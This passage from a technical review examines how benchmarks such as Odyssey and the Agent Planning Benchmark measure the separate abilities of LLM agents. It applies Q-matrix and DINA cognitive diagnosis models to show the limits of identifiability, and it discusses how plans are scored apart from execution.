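Liu and colleagues conclude that their agent with MineMA-8B can outperform Voyager in most scenarios. Three runs are too few to show much about any single scenario, since three wins out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29% (using the usual 95% confidence interval). Voyager did better against three zombies and against the zombie and skeleton together, but those results are also weak evidence for the same reason. The two agents also differ in model, harness and library, so even a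 clear difference in results wouldn't show which of these was responsible.

The comparison between LLaMA-3-8B and MineMA-8B is much better controlled, because only the training differs. Extra training on facts about Minecraft raised the total number of successes from 43 to 72. But knowledge of the game isn't one of the eight abilities, and none of the benchmark's scores show whether MineMA-8B planned better or just knew more.

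The farming jobs got five runs per model:

| Task | Baichuan2-7B | Qwen2-7B | MineMA-8B | MineMA-70B | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collect seeds | 2/5 | 2/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Shear a sheep | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 5/5 |
| Milk a cow | 0/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| Collect water | 0/5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| All 8 farming tasks | 5/40 | 11/40 | 24/40 | 31/40 | 36/40 |

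Odyssey's farming tasks are all marked with the same abilities, and collecting water and milking a cow both require a bucket. Yet the five models together collected water in 15 of 25 runs and milk in only 7, so making the bucket can't be the only difficulty. The agent also has to find a cow, and in some runs there may not have been one close enough.

The other main results, time and remaining health, are averages over successful runs only, so failures don't affect them. Some of these averages come from a single run. LLaMA-3-8B's average health after fighting the zombie and the skeleton was 0.2 out of 20, which is the health it had left after its only win.

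### The skeleton fight

Liu and colleagues give one multi-round fight in detail. The game measures time in ticks of 0.05 seconds, which the table converts.

| Round | Plan | Time to get the equipment | Calls to the model | Health after the fight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Iron sword and four pieces of iron armor | 13.3 minutes | 8 | 14.0 of 20 |
| 2 | Iron sword | 3.0 minutes | 4 | 9.2 of 20 |
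| 3 | Wooden sword | 21 seconds | 1 | 9.0 of 20 |

The agent won all three fights and spent much less time preparing for the last one. This may well reflect good use of feedback, but the planner's instructions already specify that the comment on the previous fight will indicate whether to trim the list or add to it. A simple program that dropped some equipment after every win could have produced the same three plans. A stronger test would include a case in which trimming goes too far, to see whether the agent notices and puts the right item back. Liu and colleagues also report shorter times in later rounds for other monsters, again counting only the fights the agent won.

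### Removing the planner and the library

Liu and colleagues tested what the agent's parts contribute by removing first the planner and then the library in the exploration task. The complete agent, using MineMA-8B, obtained 37 different items in one run of 80 model calls. It did considerably worse without the library, and the researchers describe the planner as indispensable.

"Without the planner" is misleading because the model still proposed every next task. Liu and colleagues removed the planner's information about the current situation, such as the surroundings and inventory, and the rules against repeating tasks that the agent had completed or repeatedly failed. They also stopped the agent from running any of the skills returned by the search if those skills were not similar enough to the proposed task. The drop in performance could come from the missing information, the missing rules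 or the skipped skills. The result is good evidence that a planner needs information about the current situation, but it doesn't measure how much planning contributes.

Removing the library also meant that the actor had to write JavaScript code, which the 8B model mostly couldn't do. So this experiment compares choosing ready-made skills with programming them from scratch. Even an agent that was excellent at choosing skills would have failed without the library if it couldn't program.

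### Marks that don't fit the tasks

Odyssey doesn't score any of the eight abilities separately. Liu and colleagues write that it can effectively evaluate different capabilities of agents, but its results are success rates, times, health and item counts for whole tasks. The table of marks is the only link between these results and the abilities, and several of the marks are doubtful.

Task decomposition is the clearest case. Both kinds of long-term task are marked as testing it, although the library works out the prerequisites in those tasks. The planner does split "defeat a skeleton" into pieces of equipment, which is a form of decomposition, but it never has to work out which steps depend on others. The farming jobs aren't marked for task decomposition, yet they need it more than the fights do because they run without the library's prerequisite mechanism. Putting "craft shears" before "shear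 sheep", for example, splits a job into two subtasks, the second of which depends on the first. This holds even though the planner proposes one step at a time and its prompt lists some of the necessary steps, which one could cite to defend the missing mark.

A test of the library gives some idea of how much the mechanism contributes. The agent made an iron tool within ten minutes in all 120 runs. The example code that Liu and colleagues published for this kind of test supplies the list of subgoals, so the planner doesn't have to produce one. With the mechanism off, MineMA-8B sheared a sheep in only two of five runs, although shears are also an iron tool. The tests differ in other ways, since shearing requires a sheep nearby, but the lower success rate is what one would expect if the library had been doing most of the decomposition.

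Liu and colleagues do not mark the combat tasks as testing resource management, even though the central decision in these tasks is how much time to spend on better equipment. Time is a resource too, because it is limited and they score the agent on it. They do mark exploration as testing resource management, but an agent that dies while exploring keeps everything it has collected, so it loses little by taking a foolish risk with a full inventory.

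A single-round fight is marked for self-reflection but not for feedback-based planning, presumably because there is no earlier fight to learn from. But while the agent gathers its equipment, the critic can explain a failed step, and the actor can use the explanation to choose a different skill. If this counts as feedback-based planning, the task should have that mark too. If it doesn't, because the equipment list stays the same, the task tests whether the agent can explain its failures but not whether it can change its plan in response.

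## What a table of tasks and abilities can and cannot reveal

Odyssey's grid of marks is a standard device in educational testing. The researcher Kikumi Tatsuoka introduced it in 1983, and psychologists call it a Q-matrix. Each row stands for a test question and each column for an ability. A cell holds 1 if the question requires the ability and 0 if it doesn't. Testers use the grid to infer a pupil's abilities from their answers. A pupil who subtracts fractions correctly except when the question involves borrowing from a whole number probably hasn't learned to borrow. With agents, the rows are tasks, so "task-ability table" is a plainer name.

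How much task results reveal about an agent's separate abilities depends on the pattern of marks in the table. With Odyssey's pattern, they reveal very little, even if every mark is right and the agents are perfectly consistent.

### Two rules for turning abilities into results

The marks alone don't predict how an agent will do. That takes a rule for combining abilities. Under the additive rule, each ability contributes some number of points, and the score on task j is the sum over the abilities it requires:

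scoreⱼ = qⱼ₁a₁ + qⱼ₂a₂ + … + qⱼ₈a₈,

where qⱼₖ is the mark for task j and ability k, and aₖ is the agent's strength in that ability. This suits tasks that give partial credit. An agent that plans very well can make up for being poor at choosing skills.

Under the conjunctive rule, an agent succeeds only if it has every required ability. This rule fits the cow task better because an agent that plans perfectly but always loads the water skill gets no milk.

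Real agents are less consistent than that, so a popular model called DINA ("deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate") adds chance to the conjunctive rule:

ξᵢⱼ = ∏ₖ αᵢₖ^(qⱼₖ)

P(agent i succeeds at task j) = (1 − sⱼ)^(ξᵢⱼ) × gⱼ^(1 − ξᵢⱼ)

Here αᵢₖ is 1 if agent i has ability k and 0 if it doesn't. The product ξᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i has every ability that task j requires and 0 otherwise. 0⁰ counts as 1, so abilities that the task doesn't require don't affect the product. The slip probability sⱼ is the chance that an agent with all the required abilities fails anyway, perhaps because there is no cow in the area. The guess probability gⱼ is the chance that an agent succeeds without some required ability, perhaps because it finds a bucket in a chest. If s = 0.1 and g = 0.2, an agent with all the required abilities gets milk in 90% of runs. Every other agent gets it in 20%, whether it lacks one ability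 or all of them.

### Four scores for eight abilities

One problem with Odyssey's table is that skill retrieval, self-reflection and self-validation have identical marks. A weakness in one would produce the same results as an equal weakness in another, so no results on these tasks can separate the three under either rule.

For the additive rule, let C be the total strength in those three abilities. Let G, F and E stand for goal-based, feedback-based and exploratory planning, T for task decomposition and R for resource management. The four types of task then give four equations:

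- single-round fight = G + T + C
- multi-round fight = G + F + T + C
- farming = G + F + R + C
- exploration = F + E + R + C

Subtracting the single-round score from the multi-round score gives F, the value for feedback-based planning. Subtracting multi-round from farming gives only the difference R − T, and subtracting farming from exploration gives only E − G. The table has rank 4, meaning that it supplies four independent equations, but there are eight unknowns. Feedback-based planning is the only ability whose value these equations determine.

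Suppose one agent has 10 points in every ability. It scores 50 on the single-round fight and 60 on each of the other three. Another agent has 20 points in task decomposition, 20 in resource management, none in skill retrieval and 10 in everything else. It gets the same four scores. A developer couldn't tell from these scores that the second agent needs help with retrieval.

Even the value of F isn't available in practice, because Liu and colleagues don't put the scores on a common scale. Adding more monsters or farming jobs would make the scores less noisy but wouldn't help separate the abilities, because each new scenario has the same marks as the others of its type and so repeats an existing equation.

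### 256 profiles and eight patterns of results

Under the conjunctive rule, each of the eight abilities is either present or absent, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible profiles. If slips and guesses are ignored, the profiles that lead to each result are easy to count.

Every task requires skill retrieval, self-reflection and self-validation. Of the 256 profiles, 32 have all three, and the other 224 fail every task. The 32 differ only in the other five abilities. Half of them lack feedback-based planning, so the only task they can pass is the single-round fight, which requires goal-based planning and task decomposition. Of these 16 profiles, 4 have both abilities and the other 12 fail every task.

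That leaves 16 profiles with feedback-based planning. They win both kinds of fight if they have goal-based planning and task decomposition. They pass farming with goal-based planning and resource management, and exploration with exploratory planning and resource management. Eight of the 16 have none of these pairs. In total, 224 + 12 + 8 = 244 profiles fail everything, and the other 12 are spread over seven patterns:

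| Single-round | Multi-round | Farming | Exploration | Profiles | What follows about the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| × | × | × | × | 244 | Almost nothing |
| ✓ | × | × | × | 4 | Lacks feedback-based planning; exploratory planning and resource management unknown |
| ✓ | ✓ | × | × | 2 | Lacks resource management; exploratory planning unknown |
| × | × | × | ✓ | 2 | Lacks goal-based planning; task decomposition unknown |
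| × | × | ✓ | × | 1 | Lacks exploratory planning and task decomposition |
| × | × | ✓ | ✓ | 1 | Lacks only task decomposition |
| ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | × | 1 | Lacks only exploratory planning |
| ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 1 | Has all eight abilities |

So the table works fairly well for agents that pass at least one task and is nearly useless for agents that pass none, which are the ones most in need of a diagnosis. If all 256 profiles are equally likely before the test, each ability has a 50% chance of being present. After an agent fails all four tasks, that chance falls only to between 47.5% and 49.6%, depending on the ability. Abilities may well be correlated, in which case failing every task would lower the chance of each one further, but that conclusion would come from the assumed correlation.

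Educational testers have had the same problem. In *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification in Q-matrix based Cognitive Diagnosis Models*, Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying (2013) describe how analyses of Tatsuoka's widely studied fraction-subtraction test often credited pupils with most of the skills even when they had answered every question wrong. When two skill profiles predict the same answers, any choice between them reflects only what the analyst assumed beforehand.

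Slips and guesses make estimation harder. All 16 combinations of passing and failing can then occur, which gives 15 independent frequencies, but fitting DINA would require estimating eight slip and guess probabilities and the shares of 256 profiles from them.

Adding the missing marks for task decomposition in farming and resource management in the fights doesn't help either. Multi-round fights and farming would then require the same abilities. The rank would fall to 3, the number of patterns would fall to five, and 249 profiles would fail every task.

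### What would repair the table

Statisticians call the unknowns in a model identifiable if no two different sets of values predict the same results. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, proved exactly which tables achieve this for DINA. The slip and guess probabilities and the share of each profile among the test-takers are identifiable if the table meets three conditions, and not otherwise. *Identifiability of Hierarchical Latent Attribute Models* (2019) gives them names:

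- Completeness: for every ability, some task requires that ability and no other.
- Repeated measurement: at least three tasks require each ability.
- Distinctiveness: after setting aside one single-ability task for each ability, no two columns in the rest of the table are identical.

Gu and Xu show with an example why more data can't replace a better table. They simulated a test of two abilities, with one question for each ability alone and eight questions that required both. This table satisfies the first two conditions but not distinctiveness. With 100,000 simulated test-takers, the true guess probabilities for the two single-ability questions, 0.20 and 0.20, gave the best fit to the data, but so did 0.32 and 0.05 with slightly different shares of test-takers in each profile.

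Odyssey's table is far from meeting the conditions. Three of its columns are identical, and its least demanding task requires five abilities. Only one type of task requires exploratory planning, and only two require task decomposition or resource management.

The smallest table that would work for eight abilities has 12 tasks. Eight of them test one ability each, and the other four are mixed. Every ability must appear in at least two of the mixed tasks, and no two abilities may appear in exactly the same ones. Three mixed tasks would allow only four such combinations, too few for eight abilities, but four allow eleven.

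Twelve tasks is not many, but tasks that test a single ability are hard to build for agents. The obvious way to isolate an ability is to give the agent everything else the task requires. For example, a tester could show the agent its inventory before and after a step and ask whether the step worked, which requires little more than self-validation. T-Eval does something similar when it continues from a reference solution. Exploratory planning seems harder to isolate, because testing it probably requires the agent to act on its plans. An isolated test may also miss how an agent behaves in a full run, when it has much more to keep track of.

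An easier improvement is to use pairs of tasks that differ in only one marked ability, as the single-round and multi-round fights do. An agent that wins the single-round fight but loses the multi-round one probably lacks feedback-based planning. This comparison works only for agents that have all the other abilities both tasks require, so it doesn't remove the need for completeness.

Grading tasks on a finer scale than pass or fail doesn't remove the need for single-ability tasks either. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of DINA Models* (2023) shows that completeness is still necessary for such tests. The requirements can change when some abilities presuppose others. For example, if no agent could explain a failure without first noticing it, no agent would have self-reflection without self-validation, and the test wouldn't need to distinguish profiles with that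 combination from the rest.

Many educational tests fall short as well. According to *Identifiability of Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnostic Models* (2026), the fraction test is supposed to measure eight abilities, but only three of its 20 questions require a single ability, so it can't be complete. The grammar section of an English proficiency exam has 28 questions for three abilities, with at least three single-ability questions for each, which is enough to meet all three of Gu and Xu's conditions.

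For tests that can't be repaired, Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying recommend grouping the profiles that no results can separate and reporting only the group. They list every profile, work out its results, and put profiles with the same results together, which is the procedure behind the table of eight patterns. If the slip and guess probabilities are known, the share of test-takers in each group can be estimated reliably, even though the shares of the individual profiles can't. For Odyssey, this means reporting most failing agents only as members of the group of 244 profiles.

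### Language models as test-takers

Researchers have recently applied cognitive diagnosis models, the family that includes DINA, to language models. Public leaderboards are a good source of data because they hold thousands of models' answers to the same questions.

*SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies. It used GPT-4o-mini to list the skills needed for each question in five benchmarks, which produced 13,276 different phrases. A program then clustered the phrases into 100 skills. Three annotators checked a sample of 780 marks, and a majority accepted 84% of them. The annotators saw only marks already in the table, so their check couldn't find skills the table had left out.

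A common test of such a model is whether it predicts answers to questions that weren't used to fit it. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. It ranges from 0.5 for guesswork to 1 for perfect ranking. Arda and colleagues reached 0.72, slightly below the 0.75 of a rival method whose dimensions have no names or fixed links to questions. But their skill scores were much more stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 when they retrained the model from different random starting points. The rival's average correlation was 0.43 or below, even after rotation to align the runs as closely as possible. This stability is a good reason to use a table, though a fixed table would tend to make scores repeatable even if some of its labels were wrong.

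*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports higher accuracy for 41 models and 35 mathematical abilities. A language model drafted the table, and experts reviewed the whole list of abilities and spot-checked 10% of the marks. For unseen questions, AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark and from 0.77 to 0.86 across benchmarks. The paper compares these results with 0.50 for a model with only one ability, but it assumes that all unseen questions are equally difficult. The one-ability model therefore had to predict the same chance of success for every question, which always gives an AUC of 0.50. A fairer comparison would have used the same table with one average profile for all 41 models. Without that comparison, the high AUC may largely mean that some kinds of question are harder for every model.

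Their results support using several tasks per ability. The abilities whose estimates agreed poorly with models' actual accuracy consistently had fewer than ten questions. Arda and colleagues' table has fewer than ten questions for 36% of its skills, which is too few by that standard.

Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Skills*, had three finance experts write and label 210 questions on 70 accounting and finance concepts. Their AUC of 0.987 is much higher than the others, but it measures how well the fitted model reproduces the answers it was fitted to. With three questions per concept, the profiles look fragile. GLM4 answered 63% of the questions correctly and was rated as having mastered 40 concepts, while a version of Doubao answered 84% correctly and was rated as having mastered only 34. This could happen if GLM4's errors were concentrated in a few concepts and Doubao's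 were spread out at about one per concept, but unreliable estimates seem at least as likely an explanation.

*Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026) is the closest application of DINA itself. It used 2,765 models' answers to 903 hard mathematics problems. A program first assigned each problem one of 28 abilities by grouping problems with similar texts and solutions. The fitting procedure then changed these assignments where the models' answers gave enough reason to. On average, a model with all the abilities a problem required solved it 53% of the time, compared with 15% for a model that lacked at least one. The listed abilities clearly matter, but a slip probability of nearly one half suggests that the table omits much of what makes these problems hard.

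| Study | Models | Questions | Abilities | How the table was made | AUC on unseen questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arda and colleagues | 3,811 | 9,523 | 100 | Language model, then clustering | 0.72 |
| Zhang, Gong and colleagues | 41 | Three mathematics benchmarks | 35 | Language model with expert checks | 0.80–0.89 |
| Kuang and colleagues | 30 | 210 | 70 | Experts | None reported |
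| Liu, Xu and Gu | 2,765 | 903 | 28 | Clustering of texts, revised using the answers | None in the main results |

Different table-makers can produce quite different tables for the same test. *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares tables for a 26-question physics test that about 614 students had taken. GPT-5's most confident marks included 41 of the experts' 76 and another 52 that the experts hadn't made. Yet its best table fitted the students' answers better than the experts' did, with an AUC of 0.780 against 0.717. The researchers rightly warn that a better fit doesn't prove that a table describes how students think. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) also proves that test results alone can't in general determine the table and the other unknowns together when only one or two questions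 require some ability.

All four studies of language models use single questions, and moving to agent runs would bring new difficulties. DINA assumes that, once the abilities are fixed, success on one question is independent of success on another. That is reasonable for separate tasks but not for the steps of one run, where a missing bucket makes every later step fail. A profile would also describe the model and its harness together. Agent runs are also expensive. Liu and colleagues tested five models on Odyssey's farming tasks, far too few to estimate how common each of 256 profiles is.

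### When agents solve a task in different ways

A more basic objection is that a task has no fixed list of required abilities, because they depend on how the agent approaches it. One agent may get milk by writing a complete plan and following it to the end, which relies mainly on goal planning. Another may get it with little planning, by trying things and responding to error messages, which relies mainly on feedback adaptation. A table that marks both abilities as required would wrongly credit each agent with the other's strength.

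Having several ways to solve a task is a problem only when they require different abilities. An agent that has to cook meat in Odyssey can start with any of four animals, but all four routes seem to need the same abilities.

In one of the mathematics problems that Liu, Xu and Gu analyzed, two quadratic equations share a root, and the task is to find the possible values of a sum of coefficients. The first version of the table listed complex numbers as the required ability, probably because the solution passes through the equation r³ = 1. After taking the models' answers into account, the procedure replaced complex numbers with solving equations and finding the range of functions. Replacing complex numbers with solving equations makes sense, since the problem needs no explicit calculation with complex numbers. But finding the range of functions has no obvious part in the solution, so that mark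 may just reflect which problems the same models tended to get right.

A row revised in this way fits the agents as a group, but an agent with an unusual strategy will still get a misleading profile. Testers can instead block the alternatives, for example by removing the chest with the bucket, or by switching off skills that handle their own prerequisites, as Liu and colleagues did for the farming tasks. This makes the marks more trustworthy, but the test then covers fewer of the ways an agent might succeed in practice.

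A table can also give each strategy for a task its own row. An agent then counts as able to do the task if it has all the abilities that any one row requires. This makes the rule more realistic but success less informative. Suppose an agent can get a bucket by making one, which requires task decomposition, or by searching villages, which requires exploratory planning, and both strategies also require skill selection. Leaving luck aside, success then proves only that the agent has skill selection and at least one of the other two abilities.

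Unlike a pupil's multiple-choice answer, the record of an agent's run can often show how the agent reached its result, such as whether it got a bucket by smelting iron or by opening a chest. A tester can then use the table row for that route. The record helps less when a run fails, because an agent that got stuck while smelting might have found a bucket in the next village if it had looked.

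## Testing planning and task decomposition apart from execution

When an agent reaches the crafting table with raw ore, it may have left smelting out of its plan, or it may have planned to smelt the ore and then not done it. To find out which, a tester can ask the model for a plan and score it without running it. A tester can also give the agent a correct plan, so that only the execution can go wrong.

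### Splitting a goal and planning the parts

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the planning of LLM agents*, write planning as a function that turns a goal into a sequence of actions:

p = (a₀, a₁, …, aₜ) = plan(E, g; Θ, P)

Here E is the environment, g is the goal, Θ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and P is the prompt. Task decomposition replaces this function with two others:

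g₀, g₁, …, gₙ = decompose(E, g; Θ, P)

pⁱ = (aⁱ₀, aⁱ₁, …, aⁱₘ) = sub-plan(E, gᵢ; Θ, P)

The "decompose" function turns the goal into subgoals, and "sub-plan" turns each subgoal into actions. For the cow task, "decompose" might return "get iron", "make a bucket" and "milk a cow". "Sub-plan" would then turn "get iron" into finding ore, mining it and smelting it. The formulas leave out the dependencies between subgoals, which matter because an agent with all the right subgoals still fails if it tries to make the bucket before it has the iron.

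You often can't tell from a written plan where decomposition ends and planning begins. "Smelt the ore" is a single action for an agent with a smelting skill, but for an agent without one it is a subgoal that involves placing a furnace, adding fuel and ore, and waiting. Leaving that line out of a plan can therefore be a planning error for the first agent and a decomposition error for the second. The model also usually writes subgoals and actions in one answer, so a bad subgoal leads to bad actions even if the model is good at choosing actions.

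Researchers' terms make planning and task decomposition harder to tell apart. *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) calls one part of its agent a planner, but uses "planning" to mean listing subtasks, such as cooking the pasta, preparing the sauce, layering the ingredients and baking the lasagna, which this report calls task decomposition.

A test could separate decomposition from execution by first asking only for subgoals, and then supplying correct subgoals and asking for the actions. A model that did badly on the first part and well on the second would be weak at decomposition. But the tester would have to decide in advance which steps count as subgoals, and the scores would depend on that decision.

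### Decomposing first or as needed

An agent can split the whole task into subtasks at the start, or it can work out one or two subtasks at a time. Huang, Liu and colleagues describe the advantages and drawbacks of each approach. Splitting the task at the start keeps the subtasks closely tied to the original goal, but a single mistake can ruin the run unless the agent can change the plan. Splitting it along the way lets the agent respond to what happens, but the agent may lose track of the goal when the task is long.

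ADaPT, whose name stands for "as-needed decomposition and planning for complex tasks", splits a task only after the agent has failed at it:

1. An executor, which is a language model acting step by step, tries the whole task and reports whether it succeeded.
2. If it reports failure, the planner splits the task into a few subtasks, typically three to five, and joins them with AND or OR. AND means that the agent has to complete all of them in order. OR means that one is enough, as when a mug may be on the countertop or in the cabinet.
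3. The procedure starts again at step 1 with each subtask. It stops splitting when it reaches a fixed depth.

Prasad and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5, so the results are dated. They used household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld), purchases on a simulated shopping site (WebShop) and recipes from Minecraft (TextCraft).

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act step by step | 43.3% | 32% | 19% |
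| Act step by step, with several tries | 47.8% | 30% | 15% |
| Write a full plan, then carry it out | 43.3% | 17% | 27% |
| Retry the whole task after reflecting on the failure | 57.5% | 35% | 32% |
| ADaPT | 71.6% | 44% | 52% |

Writing a full plan first helped with the recipes but considerably hurt performance in the shop. This makes sense because a recipe doesn't change, while a shopper can't know in advance what a search will turn up. *The Horizon Gap*, a 2026 survey, similarly concludes that for agents in general, how early a system commits to a plan depends on how uncertain its environment is, not on how sophisticated its model is.

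ADaPT's success rate depends on more than decomposition, since the agent also has to notice that it has failed and carry out the subtasks. A more informative comparison is with an agent that reflects and retries, which also responds to failure but repeats the whole task instead of splitting it. ADaPT beat that agent by 9 to 20 percentage points, which suggests that the splitting itself was useful.

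### Scoring a written plan

The simplest way to score a plan is to compare it with a reference plan, as T-Eval does, but a plan that can't work may then score higher than one that can. Suppose the reference plan for the cow task is to mine ore, collect fuel, smelt the ore, craft a bucket and milk the cow. A plan that leaves out smelting can't work, but it matches four of the five steps, so T-Eval's formula gives it a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and a score of 0.89. Taking a bucket from a nearby chest and milking the cow would work, but because only the last step matches, that plan has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.2 and a score of 0.29. Adding more reference plans would reduce the problem, but for most realistic tasks nobody can list every valid plan.

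A program can avoid this by checking whether the plan would work. It starts from the initial state, checks that the first action is possible, updates the state and moves on to the next action. The plan is valid if every action is possible and the final state meets the goal. Blocksworld, an old test in which an agent rearranges stacks of blocks, suits this method because it has only four actions and exact rules. For example, only the top block of a stack can move. PlanBench, a set of planning tests from 2023, includes 600 Blocksworld problems and 285 about moving packages by truck and plane. *PLANET* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that PlanBench also has versions with misleading names for the actions and objects. The rules are the same, so a real planner should do equally well on both. A model that does worse with the misleading names has probably been relying on what the words usually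 mean.

The drawback is that somebody has to write down the rules, which is easy for blocks but hard for a request like "plan our anniversary dinner". A checker also enforces only the rules and goals it is given. If it checked only whether each action was possible, it would accept a plan to kill the cow, because every step can be carried out.

A checker can test individual tool calls even when there is no complete set of rules for judging a whole plan. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) check the calls an agent makes during a run. A call passes if the tool exists, the inputs have the right form, any earlier result it refers to is available, and the current state allows the action. Their program records the first call that fails and needs neither a reference plan nor a language model. They point out that a run can pass every check and still not do what the user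 wanted.

The third option is to have a language model judge the plan, much as GPT-4 does in ToolEyes. This works even for requests in ordinary language, but the judge can be wrong. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with human verdicts on 720 answers. Gemini 3 Pro did best, agreeing with the humans 92.2% of the time when it could see a reference solution and 80.8% when it could not. So even a good judge relied on the reference, although it was told to accept any plan that would work.

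This reliance could bring back the bias against unusual plans. Sun and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro's verdicts with human ones. The model wrongly rejected 7.4% of the 54 valid answers that differed from the reference and 1.9% of the 213 that followed it. This bias is much smaller than exact matching would produce, though 54 cases are too few to measure it precisely.

The judge was also slightly lenient. It scored 10 of the 12 models higher than the humans did, by up to 8 percentage points, and scored only GPT-5 lower, by less than 2 points. Small score differences on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

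### The Agent Planning Benchmark

Sun and colleagues published their benchmark in June 2026. It has 4,209 cases from 22 fields, including software, finance, travel and graphic design, and some include images or video. In the two main parts, the model writes a whole plan (1,109 cases) or plans the next step (900 cases). The remaining 2,200 cases add irrelevant tools, broken tools or impossible requests.

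Most of the cases are questions from older benchmarks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made harder. One original question was how much to pay for the beer on a table, given a photo of the menu. The new version also requires applying any discount, adding a 10% service charge and 7% tax, and splitting the bill among three people. Other cases came from real use of an online agent. Two of the researchers independently checked each of the 1,109 whole-plan cases, whose solutions average about 12 steps.

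In whole-plan writing, the model receives the request and a list of tools. It writes a short strategy and then the full sequence of tool calls, with a reason for each. The tools don't run, so the model gets no feedback. In next-step planning, the model sees the first part of a recorded run, including what the tools returned, and predicts the next one, two or three actions. As in T-Eval, the part it sees is always correct.

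The judge marks each answer as correct or incorrect and grades it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The grade separates near misses from hopeless plans. The judge also marks which of six types of error occur, and one answer can contain several. The table gives the percentage of answers with each type of error for two models.

| Error | What it covers | GPT-5, whole plan | GPT-4o, whole plan | GPT-5, next steps | GPT-4o, next steps |
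| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal understanding | Misreading what the user wants | 0.3 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Incompleteness | Leaving out a subtask, or stopping too early | 2.9 | 33.5 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Constraint violation | Breaking an explicit instruction | 16.4 | 43.7 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Logic | Missing prerequisites, wrong order, circular steps | 6.3 | 36.4 | 16.3 | 31.3 |
| Tool use | Misunderstanding a tool or its inputs | 2.3 | 15.2 | 8.2 | 16.7 |
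| Hallucination | Inventing tools, facts or results | 3.8 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 2.1 |

When GPT-4o wrote a whole plan, it often left out subtasks and broke instructions. It made these mistakes much less often when it only had to choose the next steps. GPT-5 rarely left out subtasks, and its most common mistake in whole plans was breaking an instruction.

The error types don't separate planning from decomposition. Leaving out a subtask is clearly a decomposition error, but "logic" covers both missing prerequisites, which may be subtasks, and bad ordering within a subtask. In one task, a user wanted to buy all the toy cars in a picture for three nephews, plus enough extra cars to give each nephew the same number. GPT-5's plan included a step to work out how many extra cars to buy, but the later steps calculated the price without them. All the subtasks were there, and the judge called it a logic error.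 It could equally count as poor decomposition, because the plan ignored a dependency between two subtasks.

### Whole plans and next steps

GPT-5 got 74.5% of whole plans and 77.4% of next-step cases right, while GPT-4o got 19.5% and 57.6%. These scores suggest that next-step planning is easier, especially for weaker models, but they come from different sets of tasks. The next-step score is also an average over predictions of one, two and three actions. GPT-5's score fell from 87.3% for one action to 67.3% for three, and GPT-4o's fell from 73.7% to 40.0%.

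Sun and colleagues therefore also compared the two kinds of planning on the same 300 underlying tasks, using only predictions of a single action. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for eight of the 12 models, all released in 2024 or 2025.

| Model | Whole plan, all cases | Next steps, all cases | Whole plan, same 300 tasks | One next step, same 300 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
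| GPT-5 | 74.5 | 77.4 | 80.0 | 87.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3 | 80.1 | 81.0 | 86.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1 | 77.3 | 72.3 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0 | 69.2 | 58.3 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | 66.6 | 47.3 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.8 | 60.2 | 31.7 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o | 19.5 | 57.6 | 27.7 | 73.7 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 8.4 | 38.8 | 11.7 | 60.3 |

All 12 models did better on the next step, by 34 points on average (95% confidence interval: 23 to 45). The gap was 5 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 53 for Qwen3-VL-30B, a smaller Qwen model than the one in the table.

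We would expect models to score much lower on whole plans than on single steps even if both tests measured the same ability, because one bad step makes a whole plan incorrect. If GPT-4o had a 73.7% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it would get all of 12 steps right only 3% of the time. The same calculation gives 20% for GPT-5. A large gap alone therefore doesn't show that weak models can react but can't plan ahead. Both models did far better than that on whole plans, and it is unclear why the gap isn't larger.

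The two tests' different standards are probably part of the explanation. The judge has to count anything that might go wrong in a next step as an error, but it judges a whole plan by whether it would solve the task. A whole plan can also describe an input in words, such as "the list of frames from step 1", whereas a next step needs the actual value. Errors in a plan are also unlikely to be independent, since a model that understands a task will tend to get most of its steps right.

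The best models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had slightly higher average grades for whole plans (0.93 and 0.92) than for next steps (0.91 for both), even though fewer of their whole plans were fully correct. Most of their incorrect plans were nearly correct.

The two tests also rank the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A model's whole-plan score therefore largely predicts its rank on the next-step test. Comparing the two scores is still useful to a developer choosing between a full plan and one step at a time, because it shows how much a model loses by planning without feedback.

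### Do better plans lead to better runs?

A plan score is useful to a developer only if improving the plan also improves the run. Sun and colleagues tested this on 200 tasks from each of two other benchmarks. In ToolSandbox, agents use tools that change the state of a simulated environment, and in τ²-bench, they serve simulated customers. Each model did the tasks without a plan, then with a plan it had written, and then with that plan after rewriting it once in response to criticism from Gemini 3 Pro. The software that carried out the plans stayed the same.

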